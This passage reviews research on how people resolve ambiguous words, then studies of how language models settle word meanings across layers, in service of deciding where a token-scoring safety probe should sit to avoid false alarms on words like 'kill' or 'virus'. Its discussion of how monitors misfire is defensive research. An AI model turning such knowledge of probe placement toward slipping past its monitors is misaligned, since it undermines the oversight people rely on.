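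The explanation must also account for Swinney's results, since some of Swinney's sentences contained related words and still produced priming for both meanings. Seidenberg and colleagues reply that the related words often came four or more words earlier, so their influence may have faded. This reply doesn't fit the bugs sentence well, because "roaches" comes just three words before "bugs", about as close as the related words in Seidenberg and colleagues' sentences.

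### Can a strong enough sentence block a meaning?

Patrizia Tabossi's 1988 experiments in Italian challenged the idea that context influences the choice of meaning only after all of a word's meanings are active. Her sentences brought out a typical feature of one meaning. For instance, a story about ships sheltering from a storm makes the safety of a harbour prominent before the listener hears "port". With such contexts, Tabossi found priming at the end of the word only for the meaning that fitted. On this view, Swinney's sentences supported the right meaning, but not specifically enough.

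*The Processing of Lexical Ambiguity* (Kaltsa and Papadopoulou, 2024) describes a smaller study with similar results, in which Andreou and colleagues tested 14 Greek adults. They found both meanings active after neutral sentences. After sentences that supported one meaning, they found only that meaning active, both at the end of the word and 750 milliseconds later.

Defenders of exhaustive access usually answer such results by saying that the test came too late. Simpson found no priming for subordinate meanings 150 milliseconds after the word when the sentence supported the dominant one. Onifer and Swinney replied that 150 milliseconds was enough time to activate a meaning and drop it. They may be right, given how fast people chose between the meanings of "straw". But listeners often recognise a spoken word before it ends, so even a test at the end of the word might come too late. If every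 missing meaning is assumed to be one that was activated and then dropped, no priming experiment could refute exhaustive access.

Critics of the method had the opposite worry, that it detects meanings which were never active. Glucksberg, Kreuz and Rho argued in 1986 that the written word could itself bring back the unwanted meaning, an effect psychologists call backward priming. In Onifer and Swinney's experiments, the word stayed on the screen for a second and people took about 700 milliseconds to respond. During that time, someone who had just heard "bugs" and was now reading "spy" might connect the two and so respond faster. To avoid this, Glucksberg, Kreuz and Rho used strings of letters that resembled related words but weren't words themselves, and found signs only of the meaning that fitted the context.

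One reply is that deciding whether something is a word (lexical decision) gives people a reason to use any connection they notice, while reading it aloud doesn't. Sereno (1991) compared the two tasks using written words shown very briefly, 60 milliseconds before the target. Related words sped up lexical decisions but had no significant effect on reading aloud. Sereno discusses this difference in terms of backward priming and late judgements of familiarity. Tanenhaus, Leiman and Seidenberg had participants read aloud and still found both meanings of "tire" active, so backward priming is a less likely explanation for their result than for Swinney's.

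The bridge-player sentences provide a second reply. The written word appeared at the end of "spade", as in the other experiments, and had the same chance to revive the unwanted meaning, but it didn't. A critic could answer that a strong context blocks backward priming too, but would still have to explain when the written word revives unwanted meanings, since it doesn't do so every time. Backward priming may well have enlarged the effects in the lexical decision experiments, but it probably didn't create all of them.

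### What brain recordings add

Scalp electrodes can track a listener's response to a word without a second task or a written target. Coulson and Federmeier's *Words in context* reviews studies of the N400, a negative wave that appears between 200 and 500 milliseconds after a word begins. The N400 is larger for words that are rare or unexpected in their context.

In the most relevant study, Van Petten and colleagues played people sentences with a predictable last word, such as one about roadworks that forced people to take "a lengthy detour". They sometimes replaced the last word with "table", "contour", which ends like "detour", or "detail", which begins like it. The brain waves for endings like "table" and "contour" differed from those for the expected word after about 200 milliseconds. The waves for endings like "detail" differed only after about 375 milliseconds, when the sound no longer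 matched. Van Petten and colleagues had measured in advance how much of each word people needed to hear to identify it, and the waves for words like "table" differed well before that point, so listeners were comparing the incoming sounds with the sentence before they knew what the word was.

That is a problem for any theory in which the listener must find the word in memory before using the meaning of the sentence. Researchers measure time from the end of the spoken word in priming experiments but from its beginning in brain recordings, so the earliest effects of context in the recordings can come before the first test point in Swinney's experiment.

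Context can also cancel effects that seemed automatic. Van Petten and Kutas found that rare words produced larger N400s than common ones early in a sentence, but the difference had disappeared by the last word. In another study, "death" showed the usual benefit of following "life" when the pair appeared in a list, but not in a sentence that ended with the odd phrase "life in death". This counts against Seidenberg and colleagues' explanation of the farmer and the bridge player, in which one word makes another easier to process regardless of what the sentence means.

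However, most of these experiments used unambiguous words. They show that context acts early, but selective access also requires that context keep the unwanted meaning from becoming active. A smaller N400 for an expected word doesn't show that. In Lucas's experiments, context acted from the start of the word, and the unwanted meaning still became active.

### Reordered access

In 1988, Duffy, Morris and Rayner proposed an account called reordered access that combines these findings. In this account, the sound or spelling of a word activates all its common meanings, the more frequent ones sooner and more strongly. Earlier context can strengthen the meaning it supports, and so change the order in which meanings become available, but it doesn't weaken the others. The meanings then compete until one is selected, which takes longer when they are similarly active.

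In a made-up example, a balanced word has two meanings with a strength of 5 each, and an unbalanced word has a dominant meaning with a strength of 8 and a subordinate one with a strength of 2. Context adds 6 to the meaning it supports, which for the unbalanced word is the subordinate one.

| | Neutral context | Context supports one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Balanced word** | 5 against 5: close contest | 11 against 5: quick decision |
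| **Unbalanced word** | 8 against 2: quick decision | 8 against 8: close contest |

Duffy, Morris and Rayner recorded people's eye movements during reading. With no helpful context before the word, readers looked longer at balanced words than at unambiguous ones but had no trouble with unbalanced words. When the earlier text supported one meaning, balanced words became easy, but unbalanced words took longer because the text supported their subordinate meaning while the dominant one was still active.

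Researchers call the last result the subordinate bias effect. Kaltsa and Papadopoulou list many later studies that found it. They add that the ambiguous word must be strongly unbalanced, with the subordinate meaning coming to mind only about 10 per cent of the time, and that the unambiguous comparison word must be as frequent as all the ambiguous word's meanings combined. If the frequencies differ, a difference in reading time could merely reflect how familiar the two words are.

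Reordered access combines Swinney's view that unwanted meanings become active with Tabossi's view that context matters from the start. It still conflicts with the stricter context-sensitive account of Kellas, Vu and others, who hold that a context pointing strongly enough to the subordinate meaning keeps even the dominant one inactive. In terms of the invented numbers, the theories differ on whether context can only raise the 2 or can also reduce the 8 to zero. Slow reading alone can't always settle this, since a reader might be slow only because the rare meaning is harder to retrieve.

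### Pooled results and a recent exception

Individual priming experiments measure differences of 10 to 100 milliseconds in a few dozen people, so it isn't surprising that their results disagree. In 1999, Lucas combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and found more priming for meanings that fitted the context than for meanings that didn't. This is evidence against the strict form of exhaustive access, in which context has no influence at first. It is compatible with reordered access, which predicts that unwanted meanings become active to a lesser degree.

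The pattern isn't universal, though. Kaltsa and Papadopoulou tested 20 adults and 20 children aged ten and eleven, all native speakers of Greek. The study used 30 ambiguous nouns, such as *angio*, which means a pot or a blood vessel. Participants heard a sentence in which someone pours water into the *angio*, a doctor cuts through it, or someone just wants to see it. As the word *angio* ended, they saw the Greek word for "vase" or "blood". In the control sentences, the word for "paper" replaced *angio*. The table gives the adults' priming in milliseconds. A negative number means the ambiguous word slowed them down.

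| Sentence supports | Written word relates to dominant meaning | Written word relates to subordinate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither meaning | 22 | −1 |
| Dominant meaning | −32 | 11 |
| Subordinate meaning | −15 | −39 |

The first row shows an advantage for the dominant meaning when the sentence is neutral, as most theories predict. The other results are close to the reverse of the usual finding. Adults were significantly slower when the sentence and the written word fitted the same meaning. The children, who took about 1.1 seconds on average, were slower after ambiguous words in five of the six conditions. They were 230 milliseconds faster in the sixth, where the sentence supported the dominant meaning but the written word fitted the subordinate one.

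Kaltsa and Papadopoulou acknowledge that the adult results are hard to reconcile with existing theories. They suggest that their adults, who averaged 19 years of education, may have been unusually good at suppressing meanings, or that testing right at the end of the word left too little time for context to have an effect. Neither explanation is convincing. Skilled readers should suppress the wrong meaning, not the right one, and earlier experiments found clear priming for the right meaning at that same point. The design may have contributed, because every participant took all six versions of the test and so saw each written word six times, which could have blurred small effects. Each group had only 20 people, and the adults' slowdowns were significant across words but not across participants. The study is therefore more a reason for caution about other languages and age groups than evidence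 against the older findings.

### Which unwanted meanings become active

The evidence that people activate every meaning is strongest for words with two common, unrelated meanings, in sentences that give little or no indication of which is meant. Both meanings are active when the word ends, and within about 200 milliseconds only one remains active. Different laboratories found this with different tasks, and hardly anyone disputes it.

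There is nearly as much evidence that an unwanted dominant meaning becomes active when the sentence calls for the subordinate one. Onifer and Swinney found 25 to 31 milliseconds of priming in this situation, Lucas found it with words like "air" and "heir", and the eye-movement studies found that people read more slowly. How active the meaning becomes depends on the context, and a very specific context may keep it from becoming active at all.

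It is less certain whether people activate a rare meaning when the sentence supports the common one. Onifer and Swinney found clear priming of the rare meaning twice, but Simpson found none 150 milliseconds after the word, and Lucas found no significant priming with words like "draft". If people do activate the rare meaning, it is gone within 1.5 seconds and probably much sooner. How they get rid of it and whether it leaves traces are separate questions.

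For most people, the dominant meaning of "kill" is to cause a death, and stopping a program is the subordinate one. So in a Linux manual, the unwanted meaning is the dominant one. "Bug" in a spy story is a similar case. But these experiments mostly used words with unrelated meanings, like the two senses of "spade", whereas the computing sense of "kill" derives from the violent one.

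## What happens to a meaning after it is discarded

A monitor that averages scores over many tokens relies on wrong meanings fading once the text has ruled them out. In people, they mostly do. Less than a second after hearing "bugs", people no longer recognized "spy" faster than an unrelated word. Psychologists disagree about what removes the unwanted meaning, and some effects of a sentence last much longer. People can keep believing a misreading after noticing that it doesn't work, and a single sentence can change how they understand a word 20 minutes later.

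### Decay, competition and suppression

The simplest explanation is decay, in which a meaning loses activation unless something renews it. To take invented numbers, if activation halves every 200 milliseconds, a meaning that starts at 8 falls to 0.25 after a second. Another explanation is competition, or mutual inhibition, in which each meaning weakens the other as it gets stronger. Gernsbacher (1991), in *Language Comprehension as Structure Building*, argues instead for suppression by the context. In this account, when someone reads "He dug in the garden with the spade", the parts of memory that represent digging and gardens send signals that lower the activation of the playing-card meaning.

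The review *The proactive brain and the fate of dead hypotheses* cites an experiment by Nievas and Marí-Beffa in which people accessed a rejected meaning more slowly than neutral meanings. Decay alone would leave a discarded meaning no harder to reach than one that was never active, so something else must have suppressed it. But the size of the effect depended on the strategy people used, which suggests that the suppression isn't fully automatic.

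According to Gernsbacher, her 1990 experiments with Mark Faust counted against both decay and competition. Half a second after the word, only the fitting meaning was still active, and the unwanted meaning had not dropped merely because the fitting one had risen. The results from the neutral "straw" sentences are hard to explain by suppression, because listeners seemed to settle on one meaning quickly even though the context gave no reason to suppress either. Competition could explain them, since a small chance lead for one meaning would grow.

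### The "spade" and "ace" task

The best-known evidence for suppression comes from a 1990 study by Gernsbacher, Varner and Faust. Participants read a short sentence such as "He dug with the spade" and then saw the word "ace". They had to decide whether it fitted the meaning of the sentence. The right answer is no, but someone who still has playing cards in mind should take longer to give it. For comparison, other trials used "He dug with the shovel". The measure is

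interference = time to reject "ace" after "spade" − time to reject "ace" after "shovel"

When "ace" appeared immediately, skilled and less skilled comprehenders showed about the same interference. After a delay of about a second, the interference had disappeared in the skilled group, but the less skilled group was still slow.

In 1991 Gernsbacher and Faust found that the weaker group had trouble dismissing not only the wrong meanings of ambiguous words but also "rose" after reading "rows", a tractor that was missing from a picture of a farm, and words printed across pictures. Context activated fitting information more strongly in this group than in skilled comprehenders, and Gernsbacher concludes that only the weaker group's suppression was less efficient.

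Other groups also differ in how long the interference lasts. In *Suppression and discourse comprehension in right brain-damaged adults* (1997), participants without brain damage showed interference after 175 milliseconds but not after one second. Those with damage to the right side of the brain showed it at both delays. In *Lexical ambiguity resolution during sentence processing in Parkinson's disease*, Angwin, Dissanayaka and colleagues (2017) tested 16 people with the disease and 16 healthy adults, whose average age was 69, at a delay of 850 milliseconds.

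| Group | Time to reject after "shovel" | Time to reject after "spade" | Correct after "shovel" | Correct after "spade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 946 ms | 1,044 ms | 96% | 93% |
| Parkinson's disease | 1,231 ms | 1,306 ms | 95% | 86% |

Even the healthy group was 98 milliseconds slower after "spade", so a delay of nearly a second isn't enough for everyone.

Brain recordings from the same session, however, suggest that the card meaning of "spade" was probably no longer active when "ace" appeared. The N400, a brain wave that reflects how unexpected a word is, is usually smaller when a related meaning is already active. In both groups, words like "ace" produced a similar N400 whether the sentence had ended in "spade" or "shovel". Reading "ace" may have brought the card meaning back, as critics suspected "spy" did in the priming experiments. If so, the delay in answering reflects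 how easily a discarded meaning returns, and the less skilled comprehenders in the 1990 study may have dropped the card meaning on time too.

An earlier study by Swaab and colleagues, summarised by Angwin and colleagues, used the N400 to track the unwanted meaning over time. Words presented 100 milliseconds after the sentence produced a smaller N400 if they were related to that meaning than if they were unrelated. At 1,250 milliseconds this difference had disappeared, at least for subordinate meanings in sentences that supported the dominant one.

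### Fading without suppression

McNamara (1997), in *Comprehension Skill*, explains the 1990 results differently, proposing that skilled comprehenders bring more knowledge to the sentence and that this knowledge strengthens the right meaning. McNamara tested this in a computer simulation, using a network of linked concepts that contained the words of the sentence, the statement that he dug with a spade, and both interpretations, "a spade is a garden tool" and "a spade is a card". Activation passed repeatedly along the links until the values stopped changing. All links had the same positive strength, so none suppressed the card meaning. The simulated readers differed only in how much related knowledge they had, such as that people dig in gardens and that digging involves dirt.

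| Simulated reader | Activation of "garden tool" | Activation of "card" | Cycles needed to judge "ace" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.987 | 0.198 | 16 |
| Medium | 1.000 | 0.268 | 26 |
| Less skilled | 0.974 | 0.491 | 70 |

All three readers reach the right interpretation. But in the skilled reader, the extra concepts support one another and shift activation towards the garden meaning, and the card meaning fades because little else supports it.

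The simulation shows that suppression isn't necessary to produce the pattern, but McNamara built the difference in knowledge into the network and aimed only for a rough match with the data. The experiments in *Suppressing Irrelevant Information* (McNamara and McDaniel, 2004) are stronger evidence. Regardless of reading skill, people who knew more about baseball dropped unwanted meanings faster in sentences about baseball, and people with more general knowledge dropped them faster in sentences on general topics. Baseball knowledge didn't help with general topics, whereas a general ability to suppress meanings should have helped with every topic. If topic knowledge explains the difference, a programmer would drop the violent meaning of "kill" in a Linux manual sooner than a newcomer would.

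McNamara and McDaniel conclude only that suppression can't be the whole explanation. They seem right to leave a role for suppression, because a lack of support doesn't easily explain how a rejected meaning could become harder to reach than a neutral one.

### Misreadings that outlast their correction

By the time a reader drops a wrong meaning, it may already have led to a wrong idea of what happened. Researchers have studied this with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first analysis. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", most readers first take "the baby" as the object of "dressed". But "the baby" has to be the subject of "spit up", so Anna was dressing herself.

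Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, found that people who read "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" often work out that the baby spit up and still confidently believe that Anna dressed it. In the first experiment, 36 students read 42 garden-path and control sentences, mixed with 92 other sentences, one word at a time. Another 36 students saw each sentence whole and read at their own pace. After "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, participants answered "Did Bill hunt the deer?" and rated their confidence.

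A wrong "yes" isn't enough to show that the first analysis survived. If a man is hunting and a deer runs off, it is reasonable to guess that he was hunting the deer. Christianson and colleagues therefore varied the sentences in ways that should affect the misreading more than the guess:

- In "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", the deer can't be the object of "hunted", so any "yes" must come from guessing.
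- Adding "that was brown and graceful" after "the deer" keeps readers on the wrong analysis for longer.
- If the deer "paced in the zoo", the misreading is less plausible.
- A comma after "hunted", or putting the main clause first, prevents the misreading.

The misreading persisted more often when the ambiguous stretch was long and the wrong interpretation plausible. It also depended on whether the sentence had initially misled readers. Verbs like "dress" provide a further check on whether readers are only guessing. "Bill hunted" leaves open what he hunted, but "Anna dressed" without an object means that she dressed herself, so readers have less reason to guess that she dressed the baby. Christianson and colleagues conclude that readers repair a sentence only until it seems "good enough".

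Later researchers have disagreed about which part of the repair fails. In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye tracking to test whether readers never build the correct structure or build it without getting rid of the old one. They favour the second explanation. *Online revision process in clause-boundary garden-path sentences* reports a partly conflicting result. In one of its experiments, readers had not made the ambiguous phrase the subject of the main clause even after the sentence required it.

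Others question whether the errors come from the first analysis. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviews 21 studies that tested the approach and finds the evidence mixed. In a Czech experiment, garden-path sentences led to more errors about the initial misreading, but also about misreadings that no analysis of the sentence had supported, so the sentences may simply be hard to understand. In an English study, people who later answered correctly should have slowed down where the sentence corrected them, if a complete repair takes time, but they read that part no more slowly than people who answered wrongly.

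The best evidence that guessing can't explain all such errors comes from a Japanese study that Frances also describes. Its sentences meant things like "The baby stared at the actress who spilled the milk", but their word order first suggested that the baby had spilled it. Once readers know that the actress spilled the milk, they have no reason to infer that the baby did too, yet the misreading persisted.

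### One sentence, twenty minutes later

Jennifer Rodd and colleagues study a longer-lasting effect they call word-meaning priming. In a typical experiment, people hear an ambiguous word in a sentence that supports its subordinate meaning, such as "fans" in a sentence about footballers and their supporters. After doing something else for about 20 minutes, they hear "fans" by itself and say the first word that comes to mind. Answering "football" would show that they thought of supporters, while "cool" would show that they thought of the device.

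*Retuning of Lexical-Semantic Representations* (Betts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2017) reports that hearing the sentence made people 30 to 40 per cent more likely to think of supporters. If 20 in 100 people would normally think of them, 26 to 28 would after hearing the sentence. The effect was just as large when a different voice spoke the test word, and it remained when the researchers removed answers that repeated a word from the original sentence, so people don't seem to have been just recalling the sentence.

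The ambiguous word itself has to occur in the sentence for the effect on later interpretation to last. *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities* (Gilbert, Davis and colleagues, 2018) describes a control experiment with sentences about a man who accepted a "post" or a "job" at an accountancy firm. After three minutes, both versions made people more likely to understand "post" as employment, but after 20 minutes only the version with "post" did.

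Gilbert and colleagues then tested whether the effect carries over between speech and reading. Participants heard or read the sentences, and about 20 minutes later they heard or read the ambiguous words. In the first experiment, 78 people gave associations. In the second, 181 decided as quickly as possible whether two words were related. Recently encountered meanings came to mind more often and faster in every combination, and switching between speech and writing made no reliable difference. The change may therefore lie in the meanings themselves, or in the links from words to meanings if people silently sound out what they read.

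Betts and colleagues found that three encounters with a meaning had more influence than one when other material separated them, but not when they came in quick succession. Hearing the dominant meaning afterwards did not cancel the effect of the subordinate one. Over years, such encounters can change which meaning comes to mind first. Rowers, for whom "feather" and "square" are positions of the oar, tend to think of those meanings even away from the water.

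These findings concern the meaning that people chose, not the one they discarded. The effect is less clear when people choose the wrong meaning first, as the Linux question may lead them to do. Frances describes an experiment with sentences about an old man heading for the "bank" who still had a long way to swim. Mentioning the swimming before "bank" reliably made the riverside meaning more available later, but mentioning it afterwards did so only when the task required people to think more deeply about the meaning.

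### Brief activation and lasting readiness

These results make more sense if activation and readiness are separate. A meaning is active when it affects how people respond to other words at that moment. It is ready when the same word is likely to bring it to mind next time, even if they don't think of it in between. The "bugs" and "spade" experiments concern activation, which usually lasts less than about a second for an unwanted meaning. The 20-minute effects of "fans" and "post" concern readiness.

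Leftover activation probably doesn't explain those effects. Gilbert and colleagues point out that people encounter many words in 20 minutes, and if all of them stayed active, activation would soon spread through the whole network of meanings. Small changes in connection strength can last without causing this spread. Gaskell (2024), in *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words*, proposes that a fast, flexible memory system based in the hippocampus first stores recent experience with words, and that sleep helps transfer that experience to more stable memory.

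Readiness offers another explanation for why a discarded meaning can be hard to reach. *The activation–selection model of meaning* (Gorfein, Brown and DeBiasi, 2007) proposes that a word activates features of its meanings, and that the first meaning with enough active features is selected. The selected meaning's features then gain weight for the next encounter, which makes the other meaning harder to select even if nothing suppresses it. In the paper's experiments, people first met the secondary meaning of a word and then the dominant one, which made the dominant meaning more common in their answers. When the word later appeared without a helpful context, people gave the dominant meaning less often than if they had met neither, so the effect of the first encounter had outlasted that of the second.

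A discarded meaning stays at a disadvantage for longer in some tasks than in others. Gorfein, Brown and DeBiasi cite a study by Simpson and Kellas in which people who had seen "bank" with "river" were still slower, 12 trials later, to read "money" aloud after "bank". By contrast, Gernsbacher, Robertson and Werner found that people had trouble with "She blew out the match" right after "She won the match", but not when four other sentences came between them.

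A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so it can't acquire readiness through changed connections during a conversation. Its attention can still draw on earlier uses of a word, which might have a similar effect. Lingering misreadings fit neither category well. A reader who believes that Anna dressed the baby has stored a false statement about the event, and this can happen even after the reader has settled on the right meaning of every word in the sentence.

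## How models settle on a meaning across layers, and which layers to monitor

People usually drop an unwanted meaning within about a second. In a language model, the closest equivalent to that time is depth, because each layer works on the output of the one before it. A meaning that a probe can read at layer 5 but not at layer 20 was, in a sense, active only briefly. If models settle on meanings this way, a developer could avoid some false alarms just by placing the probe after the layers where the wrong meaning is active.

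The comparison with human reading has limits. Readers slow down at difficult words, but a model uses the same number of layers for every token. Readers have also usually settled on a meaning for "bank" by the next sentence. In a model, layer 5 at any later token can use only what layer 4 produced at "bank", so anything the model computes about "bank" in layer 30 never reaches the early layers at later tokens. Layer depth is therefore more like the time a reader spends on one word than the time spent reading a whole sentence.

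### The logit lens and activation patching

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows what a model would predict if it stopped early. To choose the next token, a model multiplies its last activation by a matrix, W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer (again leaving out some rescaling):

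logits at layer ℓ = W h(ℓ)

Suppose a text begins "My laptop has a virus, so it needs", and the lens ranks "medicine" first at layer 10 and "reinstalling" first at layer 30. This would suggest that the computing meaning replaced the disease meaning, although the lens can mislead because early layers may store information in a form that doesn't suit the matrix. The tuned lens, a refinement, learns a correction for each layer.

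Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy the activation at one token and layer from the first run into the second, and then run the remaining layers. If a vector copied from a text about fishing makes the model continue a text about loans with "trout", that vector carried the riverside meaning. In a related test, knockout, they replace an activation with zeros or an average and see what the model can no longer do.

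### Meanings that move apart

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tracks ambiguous words through every layer of three models. It compares the same word in two sentences, such as one about a cat chasing a mouse and one about the batteries in a wireless mouse. Depending on the model, it uses 156 to 167 pairs with unrelated meanings and 86 to 94 with related ones. The related pairs include computing terms like "mouse" and "cloud", so they are the closest match to "virus".

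They took two measurements at each layer. Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, shows how far apart the two activations point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the next-token probabilities that the logit lens reads from them:

D = P₁ log(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ log(P₂/Q₂) + …

P and Q are the probabilities of each token in the two sentences. D is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the larger models some values became infinite, so the table gives their median rank on a scale from 0 to 1. All figures are for unrelated meanings.

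| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | Cosine distance, mean | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence, mean | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | Cosine distance, median | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL divergence, median rank | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Cosine distance, median | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
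| Qwen2.5-32B | KL divergence, median rank | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the activations differ most in the middle layers and then partly converge, while the predictions differ most at the end. Related meanings show the same pattern.

Late layers are not necessarily worse for a probe, because the cosine distance between two activations can shrink without making them harder for a linear probe to separate. For example, the toy activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine distance of 1. If both gain a large shared component and become (10, 1) and (10, −1), the distance falls to 0.02, but a probe with weights (0, 1) gives scores of 1 and −1 both before and after the change. Scott and colleagues note that they did not test whether a linear probe could read the meaning at each layer.

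They did use patching to check that late layers still carry the difference. When they swapped activations between sentences in late layers, about 95 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the activation came from. The figure was 66 to 79 per cent for middle layers and 23 to 34 per cent for early ones. The method may explain part of the high figure for late layers. If the prediction comes from the patched token, swapping its activation at the last layer replaces the whole prediction, because the output depends only on that activation.

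A bigger problem is that some of the sentences reveal the intended meaning only after the ambiguous word. One pair on the published list is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The text is identical up to "pen", so under the causal mask the activations at "pen" are identical at every layer. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before the ambiguous word. For such pairs, a distance measured at the ambiguous word can't reflect the intended meaning.

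As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the distance for words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" when it chases the mouse and when the mouse chases it. In Llama's middle layers this was 0.22, against 0.55 for ambiguous words. But unlike most of the ambiguous pairs, the reordered sentences contain the same words, so we can't tell how much of the 0.55 comes from meaning. A fairer control would use one word with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences. At most, the study shows that meanings separate. It couldn't have detected a wrong meaning that rose and then fell, because it compares two uses of a word only with each other.

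In *Decoding Semantic Ambiguity in Large Language Models*, Gianolini, Paez and colleagues avoided the problem with the causal mask by putting the helpful context first. They used 48 ambiguous Spanish nouns, such as *palma*, which can mean the palm of a hand or a palm tree. A paragraph about hands or Caribbean beaches came before a neutral sentence in which someone moves the *palma* quickly to keep it quiet. People read the paragraph and the sentence, then chose a meaning. For a 12-layer Spanish version of GPT-2, the researchers measured how close the activation at *palma* was to the average vector of five words associated with each meaning. To get the effect of context, they subtracted the closeness measured after a paragraph on an unrelated topic.

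This effect grew over the first layers, fell to a minimum at layer 6 and then rose until the last layer. It matched people's choices best at layer 5. The dip means that context had less effect, which may reflect a brief competition between meanings but doesn't show that the wrong meaning grew stronger. The dip could also come from the measurement, since the vectors for the associated words came from the model's input layer and may fit later layers poorly.

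Layer 5 also doesn't correspond to a particular moment in human reading. People saw the answer options five seconds after the sentence appeared, long after they would have settled on a meaning. The match at layer 5 means only that the contexts that swayed people most also tended to sway the model most at that layer. Like the English study, this one shows context separating the meanings, but not a wrong meaning becoming active and then fading.

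### Wrong first, then right

The best evidence that a wrong meaning appears early and is then overridden comes from idioms. "Kick the bucket" can mean to die or to kick a pail. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models continue sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so". It measured the total probability of 20 words that fit dying, such as "old" and "sick", and of 20 that fit kicking, such as "angry". The study covered 245 idioms and focused on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers, numbered from 0.

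In one experiment, a sentence before the idiom supported the literal meaning, for instance by describing a vending machine that swallowed the man's coins. Oh and colleagues then knocked out one part of the model at a time at the idiom's tokens:

- Without the MLP at layer 1, the total probability of the figurative words dropped by 0.33. That layer had therefore been retrieving "die" even though the context was about a vending machine.
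- Without attention at any of layers 3 to 7, the figurative words became more likely and the literal ones less so. Those layers had therefore been pushing towards the literal meaning.

The wrong meaning appears in the first layers, and later layers counteract it. This resembles how the dominant meaning of "bug" (insect) becomes active in people's minds during a spy story. Other models from the Llama and Qwen families showed the same sequence.

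However, a knockout measures how the output changes, not how strong a meaning is at a given layer. Later layers may outweigh the figurative meaning without removing it. When the idiom had no helpful context, the model kept both readings available on separate paths. One path ran through the next token, "because", and favoured the figurative reading. When the researchers replaced the activation at that token with one from a sentence that said "die", the probability of figurative words rose by up to 0.17. The other path ran directly from the idiom to the end of the sentence and favoured the literal reading. Removing the literal reading from this path cut the probability of literal words by up to 0.25. A monitor that scores every token could therefore find one reading at the idiom and another at the word after it.

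Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found a clearer rise and fall, but of answers and not word meanings. The main test used 278 pairs of short texts that differ only in something like a negation, which reverses the right answer. For each text, Deng subtracted the logit of one candidate answer from the logit of the other at every layer. The measure compares the two texts:

D(ℓ) = (logit difference in text A) − (logit difference in text B)

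In an invented example, the differences are 1 and 3 at layer 15, so D is −2, and 4 and −3 at the last layer, so D is 7. The change of sign means that layer 15 favoured the opposite of the model's final answer. Deng calls this a "wrong-dip" and found it in the middle layers of many models, before late layers corrected it.

The logit lens exaggerated the effect in some models. It gave a dip of 0.72 for a Llama model, but the dip was only 0.023 when Deng copied the middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model produced. Dips were larger in most Qwen2.5 models. Another test supports the idea of a late correction. Deng switched off the contribution of the last 15 per cent of layers in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as it processed texts about who did what to whom. This reversed 29.3 per cent of the answers in the third of cases with the largest dips, and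 3.4 per cent in the third with the smallest.

The meaning of Deng's texts didn't depend on ambiguous words, so the result can't show that a model interprets "virus" as a disease before settling on another meaning. But it does suggest another risk, which is that a probe in the middle of a model could respond to "I do not want to hurt him" as a wish to hurt someone if the model hasn't yet applied the "not".

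### Ordinary meanings that persist

A text can also define a word outright, as technical manuals often do. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested how well models follow such definitions, using a method modelled on the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but "hospital" fits the ordinary meaning. A control prompt gives the same definition to a bland word like "class". The measure of interference is how much the familiar word reduces the model's preference for the right answer:

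interference = [log P(forest) − log P(hospital)] after "class" − the same difference after "doctor"

In one Gemma model, the two differences were 16.78 and 8.03, so the interference was 8.75. The model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", so its answer alone would not have shown the conflict.

Average interference was positive in all 11 models. For technical definitions, such as "thread" meaning a process or "port" meaning a socket, it averaged 2.54, which cuts the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 13. For pairs of opposites, such as "small" defined as "big", it averaged only 1.16. Except with opposites, interference was greater when the model preferred the ordinary associate more strongly to begin with. A manual that defines "kill" as "stop a program" might therefore not fully remove the violent meaning, especially because that meaning is so dominant.

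Wang measured interference in the model's predictions rather than at each layer, so the experiment shows a wrong meaning persisting, not rising and falling across layers or separating cleanly. Such a meaning would also be a problem for late-layer probes if it lay along the direction they read.

### Later words that read too soon

A model may settle on the right meaning of a word too late for later tokens to use it. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) explains this as a race between two processes. In one, the ambiguous word takes in the context that settles its meaning. In the other, later tokens take in the ambiguous word. If the second finishes first, the later tokens work with an unsettled or wrong meaning.

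The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. A prompt might say that the speaker is holding a fishing rod and sees a bank, and ask whether the bank is a geographical feature. A matching prompt would ask whether it is a financial institution, and the model had to answer both correctly. Lepori and colleagues made the task harder by adding up to five irrelevant sentences, which sharply lowered accuracy.

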